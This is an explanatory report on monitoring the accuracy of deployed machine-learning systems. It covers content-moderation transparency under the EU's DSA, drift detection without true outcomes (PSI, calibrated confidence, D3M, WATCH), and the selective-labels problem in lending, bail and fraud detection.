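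Selected cases can still expose a particular kind of failure. The Slovak group digiQ submitted posts in Slovak that attacked Roma people, migrants and others, and the Centre found violations in 84% of those it reviewed. A platform could use such posts to test whether its filter recognises Slovak slurs. It would need to sample its own Slovak content to estimate how many similar posts it misses.

### Asking for the wrong numbers

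In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute argues that the DSA mostly requires counts when the public needs to know precision, recall and prevalence (the share of the content people view that breaks the rules). He points out that a machine's own records can't reveal its mistakes.

Davy gives the example of Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content, which roughly doubled in one quarter in late 2024, to 66.6 million. Users might have posted more of it, Meta might have become better at finding it, or its filters might have started removing innocent pictures. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled. This suggests that Meta removed more innocent content, but we can't tell from appeals how much more, because many people never appeal.

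According to Davy, the law uses these metrics because the Commission's 2020 consultation asked companies what they already published, and the final list looks very similar to their answers. The list is in the legislation itself, so it is hard to revise. The one exception is the duty to report indicators of accuracy for automated moderation, and Davy considers what platforms have reported under it essentially meaningless. That seems too harsh for a sampled precision figure, but the law does leave room for indicators that measure very different things, such as Meta's overturn rate and TikTok's later checks.

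In 2019, a group of independent experts that Facebook had commissioned recommended that it publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. According to Davy, Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, even though it already used them internally.

This objection has some merit. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 removals and find 900 clearly right, 40 clearly wrong and 60 on which reasonable moderators disagree. Precision is then from 90% to 96%, depending on how the platform counts the 60. But the platform could publish both ends of that range, or the share of disputed cases. Meta now has a third reviewer break ties, which shows that ambiguity didn't make the measurement impossible, although recording a single verdict for each case hides how many were close.

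Part of Davy's complaint is out of date because Meta now publishes precision. Meta also publishes prevalence, but recall can't be calculated from these two figures, because precision covers the posts Meta acted on and prevalence covers views of the violations that remain. Without recall, an outsider can't tell whether Instagram's precision rose because its systems got better at identifying violations or because they stopped acting on difficult cases.

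Prevalence estimates can change for reasons unrelated to what users see. On Instagram, the estimate for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Meta was also starting to use AI to help measure prevalence.

A few months later, Meta reported that nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and credited large language models with closing gaps in enforcement. The improvement may well be real, unless related models now both remove nudity and measure how much remains, and miss the same content.

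### How far outsiders can check the figures

The EU has tried to make the reports easier to compare by introducing a common template, which took effect in July 2025. Platforms first used it in the reports they published in February 2026. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), researchers can now compare how many decisions platforms make in areas such as scams, and can check the reports against a public database in which platforms must record each moderation decision and the reason for it.

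Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the transparency reporting of eight large platforms in the second half of 2025, using 630 million database records. Every platform had problems with the format, timing, consistency or completeness of its data. The median delay between making a decision and recording it in the database was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Trujillo and colleagues found this was 65% more than the number of possible users, even counting every Dutch business and the average number of foreign tourists.

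A faulty user count doesn't show that a platform's precision figure is also wrong. But outsiders could catch this error only because they could compare the count with population statistics, and they have nothing similar for precision. Trujillo and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that X, Facebook and Instagram described much of their moderation as fully automated in their reports but not in the database. An accuracy rate for "automated decisions" isn't very informative until a platform settles which decisions count as automated.

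The DSA requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms. KPMG (2026) compared the audit reports and found that results were steadily improving but that content moderation and transparency reporting remained difficult areas. An auditor's opinion on legal compliance is useful, but it doesn't provide a second estimate of precision. Researchers might produce one if they had the data, but *European Commission preliminarily finds Meta and TikTok are failing* (Bellissens, 2025) reports that on 24 October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that neither Meta nor TikTok gave researchers adequate access.

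For now, each company draws its own sample, trains the people who label it and decides which results to release. The results could be honest and still measure only how consistently the company applies its own interpretation of its rules. An outsider may interpret the same rules differently. In one dispute, Facebook had removed a photographer's artistic nude, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the removal, and Meta restored the picture.

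A platform could test for this difference by having an outside body review a random sample of its removals. If about 10% of removals were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would be enough to estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points. The Centre already examines nearly three times that many disputes a year, so the workload seems manageable. The reviewers would be independent, as in an appeals body, and the cases would be randomly selected, unlike the Centre's present caseload.

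### Monitoring outside social media

Most other organisations face no comparable duty to publish, so there is less evidence about them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects the difficulties that practitioners report. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and the team also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme. This method is good at identifying kinds of problem, but it can't establish what share of organisations have them. The report also concentrates on generative AI, so some of it may be irrelevant to a company with a simple ticket router.

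Participants repeatedly described a lack of trusted standards, and one said that "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". A universal standard would be hard to write because the right measure depends on the use. A company whose chatbot drafts letters has to decide what counts as a wrong letter before it can count errors, whereas a marketplace can simply count wrong blocks. Rao and colleagues noticed that, when checking whether a system still works as intended, participants worried less about choosing what to measure than about finding good methods for measuring it. They also heard a complaint that organisations ignore the uncertainty in their monitoring results. The same complaint applies to TikTok's figures, which are given to two decimal places.

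Organisations also struggle to expand human monitoring as fast as they deploy new systems, and they have to pay for computing and find qualified staff. Sampling reduces the amount of review a single system needs, but it helps much less when a company launches 30 different systems in a year, because each needs its own sample and reviewers who understand the task.

The incentives are also weak. Rao and colleagues cite competitive pressure, administrative burden and the low priority companies give to sharing information. Facebook's history fits this account, since more than six years passed between the experts' recommendation and Meta's first published precision figure. Even a published figure may not be informative, as with the ambiguous 90% accuracy rate from Canada's benefits department.

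Some organisations that do monitor their systems haven't decided what the monitoring is for. One workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan was once somebody detected an anomaly.

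## How can falling accuracy be noticed before the true outcomes are known?

True outcomes often arrive too late to reveal a fall in accuracy soon enough to act on it. Cardholders may report an unauthorised payment days or weeks after it went through. A lender may need a year to discover that a loan has gone bad, and doctors may wait months or years to learn whether a prediction about a patient was right. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, point out that the harm has often occurred by then. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait a "blind period". Banks also need time to test and approve software changes, so confirming a suspected problem can take them six months or more.

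Organisations watch proxy indicators, which are quantities they can measure before all the true outcomes are known. Solozobov lists seven kinds: inputs, scores, confidence, disagreement between models, operational signals such as complaints, early outcomes, and stand-in labels.

### Comparing today's cases with earlier ones

The simplest check is to compare recent cases with those from a period when the system worked well. The marketplace could track the share of toys among its listings, their average price or the words in their descriptions. It could also track the filter's scores, which condense many inputs into one number.

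Analysts often divide the scores into bands and calculate the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = sum, over the bands, of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose the lower of two score bands held 80% of listings in January and 65% in March, while the higher band's share rose from 20% to 35%. The lower band contributes (0.65 − 0.80) × ln(0.65 / 0.80), or about 0.031. The higher band contributes (0.35 − 0.20) × ln(0.35 / 0.20), or about 0.084. The PSI is the sum of the two, about 0.115.

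Financial firms usually treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift. This change would therefore raise no alarm, even though the share of higher-scoring listings has grown by three quarters. Even if that share had doubled to 40%, the PSI would be just under 0.2. Solozobov notes that this threshold has no theoretical basis and no known error rate. A marketplace would do better to calculate the PSI between many pairs of ordinary past weeks and set its alarm threshold above the usual variation.

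A large shift can also be harmless. If toys replace sofas in December and the filter is equally accurate on both, the PSI rises while accuracy stays the same. *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (2022) tested the PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, another common way to compare two distributions, on eight public datasets. Both easily detected changes in the data, but they raised too many false alarms and didn't identify when accuracy fell.

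Tracking inputs can reveal changes that don't show up in the scores. If sellers start describing fake handbags as "mirror quality" and the filter gives these listings the same low scores as genuine handbags, the distribution of scores barely changes. A count of new phrases might detect the shift, but tracking hundreds of phrases also produces many more alarms about harmless changes, which somebody has to investigate.

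### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many systems attach a confidence to each decision. The confidences are calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so that 80% of the decisions with a confidence of 0.80 are correct. The expected accuracy of a batch is then simply its average confidence. For five decisions with calibrated confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.99 and 0.70:

expected accuracy = (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.99 + 0.70) / 5 = 86.8%

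Five decisions cannot be exactly 86.8% accurate. If their errors are independent, there is a 47% chance that all five are right, and the accuracy is 80% or lower if any is wrong. The estimate is more useful for batches of several hundred decisions. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) proved that when the confidences are calibrated, the estimate is right on average and approaches the true accuracy as the batch grows.

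Overall accuracy is a poor measure for a filter that publishes nearly everything, however. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, extended the method to precision and recall. The marketplace would need a calibrated probability that each listing breaks the rules:

estimated precision = average probability among blocked listings

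estimated recall = sum of probabilities for blocked listings / sum of probabilities for all listings

If the average predicted probability of a violation is 0.95 for the day's 20,000 blocked listings and 0.002 for the 980,000 published ones, the filter should have made 19,000 correct blocks and missed 1,960 violations. That gives an estimated precision of 95% and recall of 91% before anyone has reviewed a listing. But the recall estimate depends on very small probabilities. If the true average among published listings is 0.006, the filter missed 5,880 violations and its recall is only 76%.

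The filter's raw scores would be useless for estimating its accuracy. When moderators reviewed 500 published listings that scored between 0.40 and 0.80, they found 23 violations, whereas calibrated scores would have implied at least 200. Engineers can correct each score by replacing it with the share of violations among past listings with similar scores and known outcomes. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that uncorrected confidence scores tend to make the estimates too optimistic. It also finds that applying the same correction to every class leaves larger errors for rare classes, and proposes a separate correction for each class. This matters for the marketplace, where violations are rare.

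Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues tested their method on eight public datasets, using batches of 500 cases. They trained a model on each dataset and applied it both to similar cases and to cases from a changed setting. On data about American colleges, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 87.9% in the new setting, and the estimates were on average within 0.1 percentage points of the true accuracy. On data from an online tutoring system, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.6%, but the average estimate was still about 90%, so someone relying on it would have noticed only a small drop.

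The tutoring estimate failed because the model's confidences were no longer calibrated, which tends to happen when conditions change. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that models calibrated on old data often lose their calibration when the inputs shift. The usual remedy is to recalibrate the model, giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. This can help with input drift, but after concept drift the outcomes of the old cases are out of date.

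### Watching for disagreement between models

Models that learned from the same cases should mostly agree on familiar cases and disagree more on unfamiliar ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turned this into a monitoring method called D3M. It has three steps:

1. Train. Engineers train a model whose last layer produces a range of plausible answers for each case, from which they can draw many slightly different sets of predictions.
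2. Calibrate. They take many batches of ordinary cases. For each batch, they measure how often each set of predictions differs from the model's main answers, and record the highest rate of disagreement.
3. Deploy. They calculate the same figure for each batch of new cases and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded figures.

No step after training needs true outcomes, and the last step doesn't need the training data either. With a 90% cut-off, about one in ten ordinary batches would raise a false alarm.

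Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets where they knew accuracy had fallen. The table gives the share of batches in which D3M detected the fall.

| New cases | Batches of 10 | Batches of 20 | Batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A new collection of everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

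The results for heart patients varied widely between repeated runs, and 25% is not much better than the 10% false-alarm rate. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that small batches give noisy results. An older method, Detectron, did better in most of these tests, but it needs the original training data and has to adjust a model for every check.

D3M was also tested on a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. The model was trained on records from before 2018, and its performance barely changed in later years, so D3M was correct to raise few alarms. In another test, the model was trained only on patients aged 18 to 52, and older patients were then added. Performance fell, and D3M raised the alarm, as did the other methods tested.

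The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct answer for a given case hasn't changed. If every version of a filter learned in February that a certain e-cigarette was allowed, every version will still approve it after the marketplace bans it in March, and D3M will find no disagreement between them.

The marketplace already has an easier way to look for disagreement, because its filter combines rules with a model. After the faulty battery rule went live on Friday evening, it blocked 310 listings that the model had scored below the threshold. Anyone tracking the number of these blocks could have noticed the jump before the lamp-maker appealed on Saturday. The count alone wouldn't show whether the rule or the model was wrong, since a model trained on older listings might also give newly banned batteries low scores. But a moderator could find out within minutes by opening a few of the blocked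 listings for lamps and torches.

### Complaints, early outcomes and stand-in labels

Operational signals include appeals per thousand blocks, the share of tickets that staff forward to another team, and the share of decisions that employees override. An analyst compares each rate with its usual level for that day of the week. These signals can reveal concept drift because they come from people who have noticed something is wrong. However, they arrive days or weeks late, and they change when the marketplace redesigns its appeal form or a help desk is short of staff.

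Analysts can use early outcomes to estimate a total before all the results are in. Suppose that 30% of complaints about counterfeits usually arrive within a week of a listing going live. If Monday's listings have drawn 60 complaints after a week, the marketplace can expect about 200 in total. The estimate will be wrong if people start complaining earlier or later than usual. In December, buyers may put handbags away as presents, so that only 15% of complaints arrive in the first week. Only 30 of the same 200 complaints would then arrive in that week, and the marketplace would expect a total of 100.

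Stand-in labels are approximate judgments from another source, such as fraud alerts from a card network. They can arrive almost at once, but they need regular checking, as do the labels taken from radiology reports. Criminals who learn what triggers the alerts can also avoid setting them off.

### An experiment with online payments

Solozobov tested three of the seven kinds of indicator (inputs, scores and confidence) on 182 days of data covering 590,540 online transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. He trained a simple fraud model on the first 30-day period, then used the indicators to track it over the next five periods.

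Solozobov ran the test with the original data and with three artificial changes. The first added increasing random noise to three inputs, including the transaction amount. The second combined such noise with changes to the correct answers. The third left the inputs alone but relabelled more and more fraudulent transactions as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate was 0.2%.

Solozobov used the indicators to calculate a composite score from 0 to 1 for how well the available evidence supported decisions about the model. Solozobov also calculated a version of the score that used the true outcomes. The table compares the two versions.

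| Artificial change | Periods in which the proxies detected it | Proxy-based score, last period | Score with true outcomes, last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 0.294 | 0.167 |
| Inputs (input drift) | 5 of 5 | 0.105 | 0.121 |
| Inputs and correct answers (mixed drift) | 5 of 5 | 0.159 | 0.037 |
| Correct answers only (concept drift) | 0 of 5 | 0.294 | 0.008 |

The perfect results for the first two changes are less impressive than they look. Solozobov counted a change as detected if the proxy-based score differed by more than 0.05 from the score for the same period without the change. A real bank has no unchanged copy of its transactions to compare with. Even without any change, the score fell from 0.751 to 0.294 over the five periods, mainly because the confirmed outcomes became older and less complete.

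The proxies also ranked the problems incorrectly. In the last period, mixed drift got a better proxy score than input drift alone, although its score with true outcomes was much worse. The proxies reflected the noise in the inputs, which was weaker in the mixed case, but not the changed answers. A bank that investigated its largest proxy alarm first could therefore start with the less serious fault.

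In a separate simulation, Solozobov estimated how the evidence weakens when no new outcomes arrive for 30 to 180 days. After 60 days, the score was 0.418 if nothing else had changed and 0.242 if the correct answers had changed. These numbers follow largely from the weights and rates of decay that Solozobov chose, so they illustrate how waiting weakens the evidence but don't measure the effect for any particular bank.

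### Why some changes leave no sign

The indicators in this experiment could not have detected the concept drift. They were calculated from the same transactions and the same model as in the unchanged data, so their values were the same too.

The same reasoning applies to any method that doesn't use outcomes. Two marketplaces could receive identical listings in March and use identical filters, even though one banned a type of e-cigarette on 1 March and the other still allows it. The inputs, scores, confidences and rates of disagreement would be the same for both, so any calculation based on them would have to give the same result. But the first filter would now be wrong about every one of these e-cigarettes, while the second would be right. A method that raised an alarm for the first marketplace would also raise a false alarm for the second.

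A better algorithm can't get around this without an assumption about what kinds of change are possible. In practice, concept drift often comes with changes that proxies can detect. For example, fraudsters who adopt a new trick may spend different amounts or use different words. But they also have a strong incentive to make their payments look like everyone else's.

Quickly reviewing a small, steady sample of cases solves the problem because the reviewers' verdicts differ between the two marketplaces even though the listings don't. Suppose moderators check 100 random blocks every day, which takes one person about 50 minutes. Normally about 5 of the blocks are wrong, and the marketplace raises an alarm if the moderators find 12 or more. Chance alone would trigger the alarm about once in 230 days. If the true share of wrong blocks rose to 15%, the alarm would go off on about five days out of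 six.

Moderators need a more targeted sample to find missed violations. If sellers post 300 of the banned e-cigarettes a day, a random check of 100 published listings would include one only about every five weeks. If moderators instead reviewed 20 listings from each of 50 product categories, including e-cigarettes, they would probably find the problem on the first day.

The reviewers also need information that the filter lacks. In the e-cigarette example, that information is the new policy. If a wholesaler starts supplying fake phone chargers under the same descriptions and photographs as the genuine ones, a moderator who reads the listing will be fooled too, so the marketplace would have to buy some chargers and open them.

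### False alarms from checking every day

Engineers have long had automatic methods for detecting falling accuracy when true outcomes arrive steadily. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the error rate and raises an alarm when it climbs well above its lowest level so far. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent results and discards the older part when its average differs too much from that of the newer part. To track errors, both methods need outcomes promptly; if the outcomes of January's loans arrive the following January, the alarm comes a year late.

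Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. If the marketplace runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on fresh data every day, the chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. Testing many inputs at once adds more false alarms, just as comparing many languages does, and Solozobov's experiment tracked 52 inputs.

In simulations, *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) found that repeated tests without correction far exceeded their intended 5% false-alarm rate. Methods based on CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, kept the rate close to 5% when accuracy was constant.

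A confidence sequence is another solution. An ordinary 95% range is reliable for a single look at a sample whose size the analyst fixed in advance. If she checks every morning and stops as soon as the result looks bad, the 95% no longer holds. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) uses a sequence of ranges, with lower limits L and upper limits U, that satisfies a stronger condition:

probability that the true value lies between L and U at every time t ≥ 1 − δ

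With δ set at 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that all the ranges contain the true value, however often the analyst looks. The marketplace could update the range after each reviewed block and raise an alarm once the lower limit for the share of wrong blocks passed 7%. These ranges are wider than ordinary ones for the same number of reviews, so small changes take longer to confirm.

### Betting that something has changed

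*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that works like a series of bets. When the true outcome of a case arrives, the monitor measures how far off the model's prediction was and ranks the case against earlier ones, from close to 0 for the largest errors to 1 for the smallest. If nothing has changed, every rank between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

An imaginary gambler starts with €1 and bets that the errors have become worse. Each new rank p multiplies her money by

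1 − (p − 0.5)

A gambler starts with €1 and bets on each case that the errors have become worse. A bad error with a rank of 0.1 multiplies her money by 1.4, and a good prediction with a rank of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, she neither gains nor loses on average. By Ville's inequality, her chance of ever multiplying her money by c is then at most 1/c. A monitor that raises an alarm at €100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. Fourteen cases in a row with a rank of 0.1 would be enough to reach €100. The full method splits the money across different bets, so it can also detect other changes in the pattern of errors.

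WATCH adds a second monitor that tracks only the inputs. When it finds a shift, the main monitor gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, so that a mild change in the inputs doesn't set off the alarm. In a test on medical spending data, the standard betting method raised alarms after a harmless shift, and WATCH did not. If the main monitor raises an alarm but the input monitor has found no shift, the likely cause is concept drift. If both have detected a change, the inputs have probably changed too much for the weighting to correct.

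In tests of harmful concept drift on three datasets, WATCH raised the alarm after an average of 116 to 190 cases. An earlier method that tracked errors more directly took 537 to 803 cases with the same 1% limit on false alarms. The standard betting method was about as fast as WATCH, so the weighting helps by reducing needless alarms rather than by speeding up detection.

Prinster and colleagues also tested a version that limits the average frequency of false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one. It needed only 102 to 156 cases for detection, with an expected gap of at least 20,000 cases between false alarms. A marketplace that reviews 100 cases a day would have, on average, at most one false alarm about every 200 days, which seems acceptable in exchange for slightly faster detection.

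These delays are all counted in cases with known outcomes, since WATCH can't detect concept drift without those outcomes. At 100 reviews a day, the marketplace could expect an alarm within about two days if its filter behaved like the models in these tests.

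## What happens when the system's own decisions hide its mistakes?

Some decisions prevent the outcome that would show whether they were correct. When a lender refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. When a payment company blocks a card payment, the charge never appears on a statement, so the cardholder can't report it as fraud. Both companies have selective labels, meaning they can see true outcomes only for cases they decided in a particular way.

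This problem mostly doesn't affect the marketplace filter, because a blocked lamp listing stays in the log, where a moderator can read it and decide whether it broke the rules. Some financial decisions are equally easy to follow up. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) measures what happened after a trading program rejected a trade, which is possible because the market carries on without the trade. But when a lender refuses a loan, a reviewer can't tell from the application whether the applicant would have repaid it.

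*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem, using American bail decisions as an example. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, the court never learns whether he would have come back. It has outcomes only for released defendants, who are mostly those whom judges considered safe, so their record is a poor guide to how the others would have behaved. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing.

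The share of cases with unknown outcomes can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from the American online lender LendingClub, covering 53,367 loans issued, of which 8,644 defaulted, and 337,277 applications rejected. The default rate on the loans was 16%. Across all applicants, it could have been anywhere from 2%, if everyone rejected would have repaid, to 89%, if none of them would have. Both extremes are implausible, but a lender can't rule them out from repayment records alone. Narrowing the range requires either an assumption or new evidence about the rejected applicants.

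### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Lenders have long used reject inference, which means estimating the missing outcomes of refused applicants from those of accepted borrowers. The crudest version treats everyone refused as a defaulter. Another uses a model trained on accepted borrowers to score the refused applicants, and labels those whose predicted risk is above a cut-off as defaulters. In "parceling", the lender assumes that refused applicants are somewhat riskier than accepted ones with similar scores, so if 10% of accepted borrowers in a score band defaulted, the lender might assume 15% for the refused. Reweighting gives more weight to the accepted borrowers who most resemble the refused applicants.

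Reweighting assumes that the recorded data include everything that affected both the decision and the outcome, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance. A loan officer who turns people down over a court judgment that isn't in the file breaks the first assumption. An automated system with a fixed cut-off breaks the second, because it accepts nobody below the cut-off, so there are no outcomes to represent that group. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when nothing relevant is missing from the data.

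Researchers can rarely check reject inference against real outcomes, but *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 1,967 small loans in Spain that Monedo, an online lender, had approved at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of these random loans, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had accepted in the usual way. The researchers trained models with different corrections and used the random loans to measure how many bad loans each model would accept if it approved 20% to 40% of applicants.

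| How the model treated refused applicants | Bad loans among those it would accept |
|---|---|
| Ignored them | 23.9% |
| Labelled them all as bad | 31.4% |
| Labelled them by a score cut-off | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 23.5% |
| Labelled a selected few (their own method) | 22.1% |

Most of the traditional corrections made little difference or did harm. Kozodoi and colleagues found that correcting the estimate of a model's accuracy was more worthwhile than correcting its training. In a simulation, about 1% of the loans a model accepted seemed to be bad when it was tested on past borrowers, but about 21% were bad when it faced the full range of applicants. They propose filling in the refused applicants' outcomes at random many times, using each applicant's current risk score as a probability, and averaging the results. On the Monedo data, this reduced the typical error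 in the estimated share of bad loans from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

Without a random sample like Monedo's, a lender can't tell whether its correction has worked. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 credit applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. It concludes that the data don't determine the quantity that reject inference is supposed to correct. Two analysts could make different assumptions about the other 5,780 applicants and reach different default rates, and they couldn't use the bank's records to determine who was right.

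Payment companies can use similar stand-ins. *SR-Fraud* (2026) describes a system that infers labels for blocked payments to decide which kinds to release. In a replay of past payments, the system released the same family of payments with the inferred labels as with the true ones. Recall rose by 12.3 percentage points over an unchanging model with the inferred labels, compared with 15.0 points with the true labels. The paper cautions that this doesn't show whether any particular blocked payment was fraudulent.

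### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges release more people than others. It also works for loan officers. Imagine a lender that assigns applicants to officers at random. Anna approves 900 of her 1,000 applicants, and 90 of them default. Ben approves 700 of his 1,000, and 49 default. To find out whether a model would do better than Ben, an analyst takes Anna's 900 borrowers and removes the 200 with the highest predicted risk. The analyst then counts the recorded defaults among the remaining 700, so no outcomes have to be estimated. If there are 35, the model has done better than Ben at the same approval rate.

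The comparison fails if Anna gets the easier applicants. It also assumes that the model would refuse the same 100 people she refused, and it can't show what would happen if the lender approved more than 90% of applicants.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, 2018) also relied on the nearly random assignment of bail cases to judges. In one simulation, following an algorithm's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. They had to allow for judges who care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts, such as violent crime in particular or racial inequity.

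*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that a randomised trial can measure the difference in accuracy between two live decision systems, with no error except sampling error, even though the outcomes of refused cases are missing. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each system. The first approves 600, of whom 60 default, and the second approves 650, of whom 58 default. The second has therefore lent to 592 good borrowers and the first to 540. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the second system must have refused about 52 fewer good applicants, although nobody knows how many good applicants either system refused.

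The other result concerns a model that hasn't yet made any live decisions. D'Amour faced this situation as a graduate student advising a microlending company. Repayment records could show whether the model or the loan officers were right only where the model was stricter, because applicants the officers had rejected had no loans to check. If a model would accept 700 applicants, and officers had approved 550 of them with 33 defaults, the other 150 might all repay or all default, so the model's default rate could be anywhere from 5% to 26%. Ben-Michael and colleagues show how to narrow such a range by combining evidence from both halves of a trial, but can't reduce it to a single figure without further assumptions.

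### Letting a few blocked payments through

A fraud filter normally applies one threshold to every payment, so there are no decisions made under a different threshold to compare. The payment company can still learn how many of the payments it blocks are legitimate by letting a small random share of suspicious payments through. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes this approach at Stripe, which used the released payments both to measure its current model and as unbiased training data for the next one.

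Suppose a filter marks 10,000 payments for blocking. The company picks 100 of them at random, allows them and waits for the cardholders' reports. If 30 prove fraudulent, the filter's precision is about 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 40%, so around 7,000 of the 10,000 payments were legitimate. To learn this, the company allowed 30 frauds that the filter would have stopped.

To estimate totals, the company can weight its results as the marketplace weighted its audit samples, using the release probabilities in its decision log:

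estimated number of frauds = sum, over the payments allowed, of outcome / (probability of being allowed)

Suppose a company's fraud filter releases a random 1 in 100 of the payments it would otherwise block, and 30 of those released turn out to be fraudulent. Inverse-probability weighting divides each payment's outcome (1 for a fraud, 0 for a legitimate payment) by its chance of being allowed, so the 30 frauds represent 3,000. If the filter also allowed 990,000 ordinary payments, of which 2,000 turned out to be fraudulent, those count once each. The filter therefore flagged an estimated 3,000 of 5,000 frauds, a recall of about 60%. Without the random releases, the company would have known about the 2,000 frauds it missed but not how many it had stopped.

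The company can let fewer frauds through by releasing a smaller share of the most suspicious payments. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 payments have moderate scores and 4,000 have very high ones. The company releases 1 in 50 of the moderate group, or 120 payments, and finds 12 frauds. It releases 1 in 200 of the high group, or 20 payments, and also finds 12. The estimate is 12 × 50 + 12 × 200 = 3,000 frauds. This is about as precise as before, but the company lets through 24 frauds instead of 30. If it never releases payments above €1,000, however, the estimate covers only smaller payments, and no weighting can correct for that.

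The breakdown can also show where the filter is too strict. If an average fraud costs €80 and a legitimate sale earns the merchant €20, blocking the moderate group prevents about €48,000 of fraud but loses merchants about €108,000 in profit. The company would do better to allow those payments. It could hardly have discovered this by looking only at the payments it already allowed.

### Who pays for the deliberate mistakes?

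Of the 100 released payments, 70 are from honest customers whom the filter would have turned away. At the same prices, those 70 earn merchants €1,400, against €2,400 lost to the 30 frauds, so the experiment costs about €1,000. The company gets the information, but the merchants may pay for the frauds, depending on the company's contracts, and cardholders have to notice and dispute the charges. It seems fair for the company to refund both groups promptly and limit the size of the payments it releases.

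The stakes in lending are higher. Of Monedo's 1,967 random borrowers, about 1,300 fell seriously behind. Some would have received a loan anyway, and others got money they needed and repaid it. But a borrower who can't repay may end up with debt collectors and a damaged credit record, and the lender can't fully undo that by writing off the loan. A lender could limit the harm by keeping the loans small, excluding applicants who plainly can't afford them, and agreeing in advance to waive late fees and not report defaults. But those terms might change how people repay, so the outcomes might not match those of ordinary loans.

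Random release is hard to defend when a mistake could injure a third party. A court shouldn't release a defendant it considers dangerous just to complete a dataset, and a marketplace shouldn't sell suspect heaters to find out whether they catch fire. It is better for the court to compare existing decision-makers and for the marketplace to inspect the heaters.

D'Amour points out that when a lender approves a borrower who defaults, the lender suffers most directly and can see the loss, but when it refuses one who would have repaid, the applicant suffers and the mistake stays hidden. An organisation that counts only visible mistakes therefore has a reason to become stricter, which harms the people it wrongly refuses.

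### Learning only from what the system chose to see

Hidden mistakes can also become permanent once engineers retrain a system on the outcomes of its own decisions. Suppose a payment filter receives five fraudulent payments from a small country in its first week and starts blocking every payment from there. Honest payments from that country then can't enter the training data, so each new version learns from the same five frauds and keeps the block.

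Insurers face this problem in reverse, because they establish fraud only in claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulates an insurer that always investigates the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. The insurer's model could fail to learn the true pattern however many claims it processed. Revelas, Boldea and Werker propose choosing claims at random in proportion to the prediction. A claim with a predicted 20% chance of fraud is then 20 times as likely to be investigated as one with 1%, but either could be picked or ignored. In their simulations, the model did learn the true pattern under this strategy.

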